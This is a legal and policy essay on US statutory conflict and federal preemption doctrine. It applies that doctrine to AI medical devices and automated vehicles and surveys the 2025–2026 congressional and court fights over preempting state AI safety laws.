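American courts face the same question when two acts of Congress cover the same conduct. They use the general/specific canon, a rule of interpretation that closely matches lex specialis, and are very reluctant to find that Congress repealed a law without saying so.

*Morton v. Mancari* (1974) concerned a 1934 statute that gave Native Americans preference for jobs in the Bureau of Indian Affairs, the federal agency that deals with tribes. In 1972 Congress banned racial discrimination in federal employment generally, and non-Indian employees argued that the ban had repealed the preference. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a general statute does not cancel a specific one, whichever came first, unless Congress clearly intended it to. If two statutes can operate together, courts must give effect to both. The Court also noted that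 Congress had enacted new preferences for Native Americans in education soon after passing the 1972 ban, which suggested that Congress did not think all such preferences were unlawful.

The canon also applies within a single statute, as in *RadLAX Gateway Hotel v. Amalgamated Bank* (2012). The bankrupt owners of a hotel near Los Angeles airport wanted to auction it free of their bank's claim. One clause of the bankruptcy code allowed such a sale but entitled the lender to bid by offsetting the debt it was owed. To prevent such a bid, the owners relied on a general clause that allowed any plan giving the lender the equivalent of its claim. The Court ruled against them without dissent. Debtors could not use a general permission to do what a detailed provision forbade, because the detailed provision would then have no effect. This case is easier than the X-ray one, since Congress wrote both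 clauses as parts of one scheme and one of them dealt with exactly the sale in question.

Conflicts between separate regulatory statutes are closer to the problem of AI, and the Court has sometimes let the more specific law prevail and sometimes applied both. In *POM Wonderful v. Coca-Cola* (2014), it applied both. Coca-Cola sold a drink whose label prominently displayed the words "pomegranate blueberry", though it contained 0.3% pomegranate juice and 0.2% blueberry juice. POM, which sells pomegranate juice, sued under the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets companies sue competitors over misleading descriptions of goods. Coca-Cola argued that its label complied with the FDA's more specific rules on naming juice blends, and that those rules should displace the general statute.

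The Court rejected this without dissent. The more specific statute would prevail only if the two could not both operate in full, and they could. Nothing in the FDA's rules required Coca-Cola to use a misleading label. The statutes had coexisted since 1946, and when Congress expressly displaced some state food-labelling rules in 1990, it did not mention Lanham Act suits. The statutes also complemented each other, because the FDA does not approve juice labels in advance and cannot pursue every misleading one, while competitors watch the market closely and have a reason to sue.

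In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), the Court reached the opposite result. Investors brought an antitrust suit against the banks that had managed hundreds of technology share offerings. They alleged that the banks had colluded to make buyers purchase more shares later at higher prices or pay unusually high commissions. The Court held, with one dissent, that securities law barred the suit because the two bodies of law were "clearly incompatible" in this setting.

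The Court found the two laws incompatible because of how they would be enforced, even though no bank would have had to break one to obey the other. It assumed that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, also disapproved of the alleged conduct. But banks that sell new shares together must share information and agree on prices, and the SEC permits some discussions with buyers while forbidding others that look very similar. Juries across the country, applying antitrust law without the SEC's expertise, would draw the line in different places. Because a losing defendant in an antitrust suit pays three times the damage, the Court expected banks to avoid lawful and useful cooperation as well.

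The cases differed in three ways. First, the SEC actively used its power over the conduct, issuing detailed rules and bringing enforcement actions, while the FDA left most juice labels unexamined. Second, a bank could not easily avoid antitrust suits without giving up cooperation that the SEC allowed, whereas Coca-Cola could change its label and still comply with the FDA's rules. Third, investors could sue under securities law, but competitors cannot sue under the food statute, so barring POM's suit would have left misleading labels largely to an overstretched FDA. Specificity decided neither case, although the rules on juice names and on share offerings were each far more specific than the statute on the other side.

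*Mancari* suggests that if Congress passed a general AI law without mentioning medical devices, the FDA's powers over them would survive. A suit over the X-ray software would be harder to predict. The same statute governs juice labels and medical devices, but the FDA reviews this software and its proposed labelling before sale. The maker would therefore have a better defence than Coca-Cola had if a competitor attacked wording that the FDA had examined. A competitor's suit over a claim in a later advertisement, such as that the program outperforms radiologists, would be much more like *POM Wonderful*.

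## How federal law displaces state law in the United States

Two acts of Congress have equal rank, so courts needed another way to choose between them in the cases on juice labels and share offerings. But a federal law outranks a state law, because the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Preemption disputes are about whether the laws conflict and how much state law Congress meant to displace.

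The state law that federal law can displace includes the judge-made rules under which injured people sue. If juries can hold a company liable for a missing warning, the company in effect has a duty to add one, and the Supreme Court usually treats that duty as a state requirement. Preemption can therefore block these suits, which are one of the main ways to make the maker of a harmful AI product pay, since the United States has no general federal AI law.

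### Express, field and conflict preemption

Congress can displace state law expressly, by writing a preemption clause, or by implication. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, divides implied preemption into field and conflict preemption.

The reach of an express preemption clause depends on its wording. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars state laws "related to" an airline's prices, routes or services, and the Supreme Court has used it to stop states from policing fare advertisements. A railway statute displaces state rules only once a federal rule is "covering" the same subject. In one crossing case, federal speed limits defeated a claim that the train was going too fast, but federal rules on level crossings did not defeat a claim that the warning devices were inadequate. Other clauses bar state requirements "in addition to,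 or different than" federal ones, so even a stricter state rule is displaced. In 2012 that wording invalidated a set of California slaughterhouse rules, even though slaughterhouses could have obeyed both the state and federal rules. A state may still impose a duty that matches the federal one and let injured people claim damages when it is broken.

Field preemption goes further and displaces even state laws that duplicate federal law. It applies where federal regulation is so pervasive that Congress left states no room, or where the federal interest is dominant. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona provision that made it a state crime to break a federal rule on carrying immigration papers, although the state had only copied the federal duty. Courts are slow to find that Congress has occupied a field, and a long and detailed statute is not enough by itself. Even though federal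 law occupies the field of nuclear safety, the Court allowed punitive damages against a plutonium laboratory under state law. AI has no comparable federal scheme, so a field preemption argument against state AI rules would be weak.

Conflict preemption has two branches. Impossibility preemption applies when a company cannot comply with both laws, which is a contradiction in the sense used earlier. The Court's example is a federal ban on selling avocados with more than 7% oil alongside a state ban on selling those with less than 8%. Here too, the laws still conflict even though the company could stop selling the product. Obstacle preemption applies when a company can obey both laws but the state law frustrates the purpose of the federal one. In 2000 the Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies for doing business in Burma, even though the state shared Congress's aims,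 because Congress had given the president flexible sanctions to bargain with.

Obstacle preemption is the most contested branch because judges must work out a purpose that Congress may never have written down. Justice Thomas wants to abandon it and Justice Gorsuch has joined him, but Adkins and colleagues described this position as a minority view in 2023.

### The presumption, floors and savings clauses

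Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not displace the states' traditional powers over matters such as health and safety unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". The Supreme Court has called this presumption a cornerstone of preemption law but has decided many preemption cases without mentioning it. In 2016 the Court suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute has a clause expressly displacing state law, and appeals courts have since disagreed about how broadly to read that decision. It is also unclear whether the presumption applies in areas the federal government has long regulated. The Court refused to apply it to shipping in 2000, then applied it to drug labels in 2009 despite a century of federal regulation.

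A federal standard can be a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. One statute can contain both. For example, states may restrict the sale or use of a pesticide more tightly than the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does, or ban it outright, but as The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) explains, they may not require changes or additions to its label.

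Congress often adds a savings clause to protect state law. Some clauses provide that the statute does not displace certain state laws, or that it displaces only inconsistent ones, and may specify that a more protective state law is not inconsistent. Others preserve existing remedies. A third type, common in product safety statutes, provides that complying with the federal standard does not excuse a company from liability under state law. This type protects state law less than its wording suggests, as the first of the car cases showed.

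### Car restraints

Alexis Geier was injured in a crash in a 1987 Honda Accord that had no airbag, and sued Honda for not fitting one. Federal rules required only some cars of that year to have passive restraints, which work without any action by the occupant, and let manufacturers choose the type, such as airbags or automatic seat belts. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that federal law barred the suit.

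The car safety statute has an express clause, which stops states from setting a different safety standard for the same aspect of a car's performance, and a savings clause of the third type. The Court read the savings clause as exempting injury suits from the express clause but not from conflict preemption. It then found that the suit obstructed a federal plan, because a legal duty to install airbags would have ended the mix of devices that the Department of Transportation wanted on the road. The department wanted the mix in order to learn which devices worked best and to encourage cheaper and safer ones. It also knew that airbags could injure children, and it feared a public backlash against compulsory airbags, like the one against an earlier device that kept a car from starting until the driver buckled up.

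Eleven years later, the Court considered a newer version of the same regulation in *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America* (2011). Thanh Williamson died in a 1993 Mazda minivan while wearing a lap belt in a rear aisle seat, and two relatives wearing lap-and-shoulder belts survived. The regulation let manufacturers install either type of belt in that seat. A California court dismissed the family's suit because, as in the airbag case, the suit would take away a choice that federal rules allowed. The Supreme Court reversed the dismissal without dissent.

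The two cases differed in the regulator's reason for leaving manufacturers a choice. By 1989 the Department thought lap-and-shoulder belts were safer, expected people to accept them and had no interest in a mix of belt types. It had not required them in those seats mainly because of the cost. The Court pointed out that most safety standards rest on some judgment about cost, so if that were enough to displace state law, nearly every federal minimum would become a maximum. The Court also considered the government's view of its regulation, which was that the airbag suit conflicted with its aims and the seat belt suit did not.

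In *Williamson*, Justice Thomas agreed with the result but thought the Supreme Court had overcomplicated the question, which the savings clause already answered. Sotomayor (2011), writing separately, accepted that ordinary conflict preemption still applies, but stressed that a federal rule does not displace state law merely by offering a choice between options.

### Drug labels

Diana Levine lost part of an arm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug by a risky method. A Vermont jury agreed with her that the label should have warned more strongly against that method. Wyeth argued that it could not comply with both the verdict and the FDA, which had approved the label. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected this argument because FDA rules let the maker of a brand-name drug strengthen a warning without waiting for approval.

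Two years later, the Court reached the opposite result in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011). Gladys Mensing had developed a severe movement disorder after taking a generic stomach drug, and she too blamed an inadequate label. But a generic drug must carry the same label as the brand-name original, so its maker could not add a warning alone. It could have asked the FDA to change both labels. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this was not enough to save her state-law claim, because the test is what a company can do independently, without the federal government's "special permission and assistance".

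The difference was therefore who controlled the label. The majority admitted that the outcome made little sense from the patient's point of view, since Mensing could have sued if the pharmacist had given her the brand-name version. Even a brand-name maker, which controls its label, can escape liability by showing that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for a warning and that the agency refused to allow it.

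### Medical devices

The federal medical device statute expressly bars state requirements "different from, or in addition to" federal ones on a device's safety or effectiveness. Whether a patient can sue depends largely on which FDA review route the device went through.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let Lora Lohr sue Medtronic under state law after part of her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. The FDA had let the company sell the pacemaker after a 510(k) notification, but this did not displace her claims because the agency had compared the device with an older product and had not decided that its design was safe. Such a review took about 20 hours on average, against 1,200 for the full process, known as premarket approval. The general federal rules on manufacturing and labelling, which applied to nearly all devices, were also not specific enough to displace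 state claims.

Charles Riegel was injured when a balloon catheter burst during a heart procedure. The device had premarket approval, which meant that the FDA had reviewed its safety, effectiveness and label, and that the maker could not make changes that affected safety without permission. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), eight justices held that this approval imposed federal requirements, so a jury could not demand a safer design or a stronger warning. Claims that a maker violated the federal requirements can still proceed.

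In June 2026 the Supreme Court extended this reasoning to pesticides in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*. John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed a cancer of the lymphatic system. A Missouri jury awarded him more than $1 million because the label had no cancer warning, although the EPA had repeatedly approved the label without one. Seven justices held that the approved label was a binding federal requirement and a state could not add to it. They rejected Durnell's argument that Missouri and federal law both required adequate warnings, saying it was pitched at "far too high a level of generality". Justices Jackson and Gorsuch dissented, and according to The Regulatory Review they considered the state duty parallel to the federal one. The law firm Dechert expects the ruling to matter for other products with similar clauses, including cosmetics and non-prescription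 drugs.

The majority also explained why an earlier suit over pesticides had survived. The farmers in that suit had complained that a product did not work as its label promised, and the EPA had not reviewed whether it worked. An agency's approval displaces state law on the matters the agency examined.

### Suing over an AI medical device

Suppose the chest X-ray software described earlier misses a collapsed lung, and the patient's family sues the maker in Texas. They allege that the maker trained the software on too few images from portable X-ray machines, that the label did not mention the software's poor results on such images, and that the hospital received a version the FDA had not reviewed.

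Like most AI medical devices, this kind of program reaches the market through a 510(k), so *Lohr* is the starting point and all three claims probably survive. The maker's best reply is that the FDA has set special controls for triage software, covering how makers test it and what its label discloses. Requirements written for one type of device can displace state law even without premarket approval, as a federal appeals court held in 1997 for detailed FDA rules on tampon warnings. But the controls for triage software are looser. They require makers to describe situations in which the program may fail but leave makers to identify them, so a claim that the maker hid a known weakness looks parallel to the federal duty.

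The maker might also argue, as the manufacturers did in the generic drug case, that it could not have improved the program without FDA clearance, because a change that could significantly affect a device's safety needs a new 510(k). If courts accepted that argument, they would undo much of *Lohr*, because the pacemaker's maker faced a similar restriction.

The first triage program, from Viz.ai, took a third route, De Novo, which is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no equivalent on the market. The FDA assesses safety and effectiveness on this route, so the maker has a stronger case for displacing state law than Medtronic had in 1996. But later products that rely on the new category go through a 510(k), and the controls apply to a whole category instead of fixing one product's design. Neither device case settled how to treat this route.

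With premarket approval, the family would probably lose the first two claims. The claim about the altered version would survive, because there the family alleges that the maker departed from what the FDA approved. The family could not sue the maker for deceiving the FDA, because the Court held in 2001 that policing such fraud is the agency's job. Federal law gives injured patients no claim of their own, so they may get no compensation from the maker, though they can still sue a hospital or radiologist for careless treatment.

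Software that changes after sale complicates preemption. Since 2022 the FDA has had express power to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, so a maker can retrain the program within that plan without applying again. A family might argue that the maker should have retrained it sooner. If the approved plan required retraining at that point, the claim would parallel a federal requirement and could go ahead. If the plan only allowed retraining, a court following *Riegel* would probably treat the claim as an additional state requirement, even though the maker was free to retrain.

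### Suing over an automated vehicle

Federal car standards cover parts such as brakes, lights and seat belts. The express preemption clause applies only when a federal standard is in effect for the same aspect of performance, so where no standard covers how well driving software must perform, states can set their own rules on it. The savings clause keeps injury suits outside the express clause in any case. To have such a suit preempted, a manufacturer would need to show that it conflicts with federal law, and without a federal standard it would be hard to identify a federal objective that a jury's verdict obstructs.

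A future standard could change the answer, depending on the regulator's published reasons for it. The Department of Transportation might, for example, let makers of automated cars choose between cameras alone and cameras with lidar, which measures distance with lasers. If it did so to compare the two on the road and find out which was safer, a suit over the lack of lidar would resemble the airbag case and probably fail. If it thought lidar safer but too expensive to require, the suit could proceed under the seat belt case.

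Courts are already hearing suits over less advanced systems, which assist a driver who must stay alert. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami awarded about $243 million against Tesla over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system. *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) reports that the family of a 76-year-old woman who died when a Tesla hit her home has sued, blaming a defective design. The facts may be a bigger obstacle for that family than federal law. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that federal crash investigators found the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

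### Why a policy of not regulating seldom preempts

In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court rejected a version of an argument companies sometimes make, that a federal decision to leave a technology alone also protects it from the states. A boat's propeller had killed a woman who fell overboard, and the Coast Guard had considered requiring propeller guards but decided against it. The Court held that her husband could still sue the engine's maker for not fitting one, because declining to impose a duty does not forbid others from imposing it. Arnold & Porter (2010) argued in a brief supporting Mazda in the seat belt case that this ruling did not apply where a regulator had deliberately kept two options open, but Mazda lost.

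Congress can deregulate an industry and bar state rules in the same statute, as it did for airlines. The Constitution lets Congress regulate people and companies but not give orders to state legislatures, so a preemption clause must in substance grant a right to private parties or restrict them. The airline clause meets this test because it gives airlines a right to set fares and routes free of state control. An agency's decision that a subject should go unregulated can also preempt state law to some extent, if Congress gave the agency power over that subject. In 2018 a federal appeals court blocked Minnesota's rules for internet telephone calls, relying on a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) policy of leaving certain internet services unregulated. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, doubted that such a policy counts as "law" under the Supremacy Clause.

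An agency can also lose the power to preempt state law by giving up its own authority to regulate. When the FCC repealed its rules on equal treatment of internet traffic, it tried to bar states from passing their own. A federal appeals court struck down that bar in 2019 because the agency had given up the legal authority over broadband that could have supported the bar.

### Executive orders and voluntary frameworks

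The same requirement of authority limits the executive branch generally. *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017), a guide from the legal advocacy group Better Balance, quotes the Supreme Court in saying that an agency "literally has no power to act" against state law until Congress confers it. Agencies do use this power when they have it, as the federal banking regulator did against state lending laws. But an agency's opinion that federal law displaces state law is not enough. Before the Levine case, the FDA had declared in the introduction to a regulation that its approval of drug labels displaced suits like Levine's. The Court gave this no weight, partly because the agency had not let the states comment on it first.

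An executive order can displace state law only if it has a basis in a statute or in the president's own constitutional powers. President George W. Bush directed state courts to give effect to an international judgment about foreign prisoners who had not been told of their right to contact their consulates. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court sided with Texas because Congress had not made the judgment binding in domestic law. The president has more power in foreign affairs, where some agreements with other governments have displaced state law, but that power does not extend to ordinary product safety. Executive Order 14365, the December 2025 order against state AI laws, is subject to the same limit.

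Voluntary frameworks have even less power to displace state law. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework imposes no requirements, so a state rule cannot be "different from" it under an express preemption clause, and it never prevents a company from obeying state law. A developer could offer its adherence to the framework as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury could still find that it should have done more.

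## The American fight over preempting state AI laws

Since executive orders and voluntary frameworks have little power to displace state laws, opponents of state AI laws have asked Congress for a preemption statute. Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. Opponents have also challenged individual state laws on constitutional grounds unrelated to preemption.

### The moratorium and the executive order

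The broadest proposal was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 in a large tax and spending package. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium covered laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, but allowed laws that made AI easier to adopt.

The House version was ordinary express preemption. The Senate was using a budget procedure that allows only provisions affecting federal spending or revenue, so senators instead made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money, which a state could refuse if it preferred to keep its AI laws. A compromise to shorten the moratorium from ten years to five collapsed, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

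On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which relied on powers that federal agencies already had.

- The Justice Department had to set up a task force to sue states. It could argue that their AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal rules or are unlawful for some other reason.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify state laws that it considered onerous and to refer suitable ones to the task force.
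- States with onerous laws could lose part of their federal broadband money.
- The FCC and the Federal Trade Commission had to consider whether their own powers displaced some state rules.
- White House advisers had to recommend legislation to displace state laws that conflicted with the administration's AI policy, as Mitchell (2026) recalled in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.

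A 2023 Supreme Court decision weakens the interstate commerce argument. The Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states. It held that a state law is not invalid merely because it changes how companies elsewhere work. A state AI law that treats local and distant developers alike can be defended on the same grounds. The threat to broadband money is also limited, because a president cannot attach new conditions to money that Congress has already appropriated.

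In March 2026, the White House sent Congress its legislative framework, which recommended barring states from regulating AI development but leaving general laws, such as those against fraud, in place. It also opposed a new federal AI regulator. The framework had no legal force, but the bill that Congress discussed most that summer also distinguished between developing AI and using it.

### Two lawsuits by xAI

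On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's original AI act, SB24-205. The act required developers and users of software for decisions such as mortgages, student admissions and hiring to disclose information and prevent algorithmic discrimination. Later that month the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the suit on xAI's side. It claimed that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and did not argue preemption.

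The department attacked two features of the law. Colorado made companies responsible for disparate impact, meaning unintended differences in a product's results by race or sex. The department argued that this pushed companies to discriminate, because they can hardly prevent such differences without taking race and sex into account. The law also exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, which in the department's view favoured some groups over others.

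The objection to the exemption was stronger than the objection to the duty. Federal law has restricted unintentional disparate impact in employment since 1971, so an argument that defeated Colorado's duty might defeat the federal one too. Justice Scalia warned in 2009 that the courts would eventually have to decide whether disparate-impact rules are compatible with equal protection.

Colorado's legislature acted before that happened, replacing the act in May with a lighter law that dropped the duty the suit challenged. The suit may have hastened the repeal but cannot fully explain it, because the legislature had already postponed the original act in 2025.

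Minnesota has defended its ban on "nudification" technology. The ban covers tools that generate realistic images of intimate body parts that were not in the original picture, according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a case page on AI Challenge Watch, which tracks lawsuits against state AI rules. Each violation can cost $500,000. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect. It argued that the ban violates the First Amendment by restricting speech based on its content and covering too much lawful expression.

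The court refused an emergency order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law was signed. It also found no irreparable harm to the company and held that the public interest and the balance of harms "steeply" favoured the state. The judge did not consider whether xAI was likely to win, so the free-speech question is still open. xAI appealed the same day.

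Constitutional rulings of this kind would limit Congress as well as the states. If Minnesota's ban violates the First Amendment, a federal ban with the same wording would too. After a preemption ruling, Congress could still pass a law letting states regulate the subject.

### The proposals before Congress

Members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The table compares the moratorium with later proposals that combine federal safety rules with a clause on state law.

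| Proposal | State laws displaced | State laws saved | Federal rules in their place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | Laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI, for ten years | General laws and laws that make AI easier to adopt | None |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, for three years | General laws, injury suits, rules on releasing or using AI | Safety plans, incident reports, licensed auditors |
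| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | General laws, rules for deployers and users, laws protecting minors, states' own purchases and use | Similar duties that grow with the developer's size, plus emergency orders |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | State AI laws, to an unpublished extent | Unpublished | A duty of care and a federal power to block models |
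| Anthropic's bill (October 2026) | Some state laws, in wording under revision | Unclear until the revision | Outside evaluation without licences, and court orders against dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act outline (November 2026) | None that are stronger than the federal rules | Stronger state laws | No statutory text yet |

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It is 269 pages long, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety plan and hire auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. State attorneys general could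 choose to receive the reports and could sue to enforce the rules.

These duties closely follow California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which the draft was meant to replace. But the Future of Privacy Forum found several differences. The draft copied California's deadlines for incident reports, which are mostly looser than the 72 hours in New York and Illinois. It also omitted California's duty to report a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, so displacing SB 53 would have left that risk uncovered.

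The two representatives introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would put deception back on the list of reportable incidents. All developers of models above California's computing threshold would publish a report on each new model. Large developers would also need a safety plan and a yearly audit, and the very largest would have to retain a licensed assessor. A developer counts as large if its revenue exceeds $50 million and it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.

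California's test is annual revenue above $500 million. A company with $700 million in revenue and $600 million in development spending would therefore need a published safety plan in California but not under the FRONTIER Act. If the act stopped California from requiring the plan, no regulator would require one. A company with little revenue and very high spending could face the federal duty but not the state one. The summary is also unclear about whether the act would override existing state laws, because it describes a ban on "new substantive obligations" but names the three existing state laws as the preemption clause's target.

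The bill would also limit the federal government. Section 8 of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground in any other way. This limit responds to the Commerce Department's use of export controls in June to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it.

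Reactions were warmer than in June. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far and praised its narrower preemption, according to Capitol Releases. The lobbying group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still displaced state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. State whistleblower laws would probably survive, however, since they are not rules on transparency, audits or incident reports.

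The other proposals are less settled. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Companies could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block a model, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and others close to the talks. Without a text, people outside the talks can't tell how many state laws the bill would displace.

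In October, Politico published a confidential draft of Anthropic's bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court, The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The company conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

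In November, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the SAFE AI Act, which would instead set minimum federal rules and let states keep stronger laws.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that bill as pending in committee since 23 July. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (7 December 2026), Klaassen, Klonick and Smith expect state laws to remain a patchwork but think the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

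### Development and use

The June draft would have preempted state laws on developing AI models but not state laws on using them. It defined development as what a developer does before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning a model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Some state laws are easy to classify under this distinction, but others are very hard.

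The clause's wording also matters. Trahan's office summarised it as covering laws "specifically targeting" development, which suggests that the lawmakers' aim decides whether a law is covered, but the clause itself used "specifically regulating". *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), by a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, argues that courts would probably look at a law's effect. In the slaughterhouse case, for example, the Supreme Court treated California's ban on selling certain meat as a regulation of slaughterhouses. On this reading, a state law would be preempted if developers could realistically comply only by changing how they develop models, even if its text mentions only deployment.

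SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the plan must cover independent assessments, internal governance, the security of unreleased model weights and responses to incidents. Most of this happens before release, so the June draft would displace it. But the duty to report an incident involving a model already on sale applies after deployment, so California could argue that it is among the state rules the draft preserves, although Trahan and Obernolte meant to replace the whole law. The FRONTIER Act removes that argument because it explicitly displaces state rules on incident reporting.

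Suppose a state requires employers to check whether their recruitment software rejects too many older applicants. An employer can comply by changing how it uses the software, such as by adjusting the cut-off score, adding human review or dropping the software. If the state instead requires the software's maker to prevent the bias, the maker may have to change how it develops the model, by altering the training data or retraining the model before sale. An employer that fine-tunes a model on its own staff records could count as both a user and a developer.

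Bullock thinks the June draft would almost certainly displace even Colorado's lighter replacement law. Applicants could still sue under general discrimination laws, which the draft preserves, but the state could no longer require developers to look for bias in advance. The FRONTIER Act would leave employers' and developers' duties in place, since neither concerns catastrophic risk.

Minnesota's ban on nudification tools looks like a rule on offering a product. A company that runs its own image generator can comply by refusing certain requests or filtering the results, without retraining its model, so the ban would probably survive the June draft. The answer might differ for a developer that publishes its model's weights, because it cannot filter images generated on other people's computers. Its only reliable way to comply may be to train the model differently.

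Texas prohibits developing AI systems intended to produce illegal deepfakes or images of child sexual abuse. Bullock expects the draft to displace that prohibition. The draft would then treat two laws against much the same harm differently, because Minnesota regulates the product and Texas regulates its development. The FRONTIER Act would leave both laws in place, but it would not help Minnesota defend its law against xAI's free-speech claim.

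The draft's sponsors also found the line hard to apply. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft would partly displace a California law requiring companies to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. Yet a company can add a watermark when its product generates an image, well after training ends.

### Arguments for a single national rule

Supporters of preemption most often point to cost. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that experience with other digital technologies shows a patchwork of state rules to be costly, confusing and self-defeating. Companies do bear real costs from following many different state laws on privacy, hiring and chatbots.

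The FRONTIER Act would leave most state AI laws in place and preempt the ones that differ least from each other. According to Bullock, the transparency duties in California, New York and Illinois are substantially identical, so a developer can reuse most of its compliance work. Preemption would therefore save developers little today, though it could save them more if other states adopted their own versions.

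Trahan's office makes a more specific argument about small developers. A California law requires AI developers of every size, including start-ups and open-source projects, to publish summaries of their training data. The June draft would have displaced that law and concentrated transparency duties on the largest companies. Congress could also protect small developers with a size threshold and keep the rule for everyone else.

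Obernolte and Trahan argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI's risks cross state lines. This is a good reason for a federal minimum, because a careless developer in one state can harm people in all the others, but it doesn't justify preventing states from requiring more.

A better argument is that state governments are limited in what they can do. Illinois requires audits but has given no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them, and the companies choose and pay their auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by being lenient. xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a safety plan that he considers cursory, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. A federal agency could set minimum standards and revoke an auditor's licence.

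Defenders of state law reply that a federal floor would provide the same expertise without displacing state laws. They are right about the law, but they overlook the politics. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and Trahan accepted it in exchange for binding federal duties. Some Republicans may not vote for those duties without preemption. Whether the bargain is worthwhile depends on how well the federal agency would work. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts that the agency would be unprepared and underpowered, and notes that it could raise the computing threshold for coverage but not lower it.

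### Arguments for keeping state laws

Bullock's main objection to the June draft was that it would have preempted future state laws regulating AI development. SB 53 and its counterparts are light, and their supporters meant them as a foundation. States will probably pass stricter laws as models improve and their risks become harder to deny. Trahan's office replied that the three-year limit would force Congress to return to the subject. But three years is a long time in AI, and states have passed safety laws far more easily than Congress has. Bullock warns that a framework adequate for 2026 could stay in place after it becomes inadequate.

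Defenders also value states as places to experiment. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls them "laboratories of democracy" that are trying out different approaches to AI. The June draft supports this point, since it borrowed some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from California. State experiments are less informative for frontier models, however, because the same few companies develop these models for the whole country and tend to publish one safety plan for everybody, so nobody can compare a state that requires plans with one that does not. Experiments with hiring rules or chatbots reveal more because the people affected differ from state to state.

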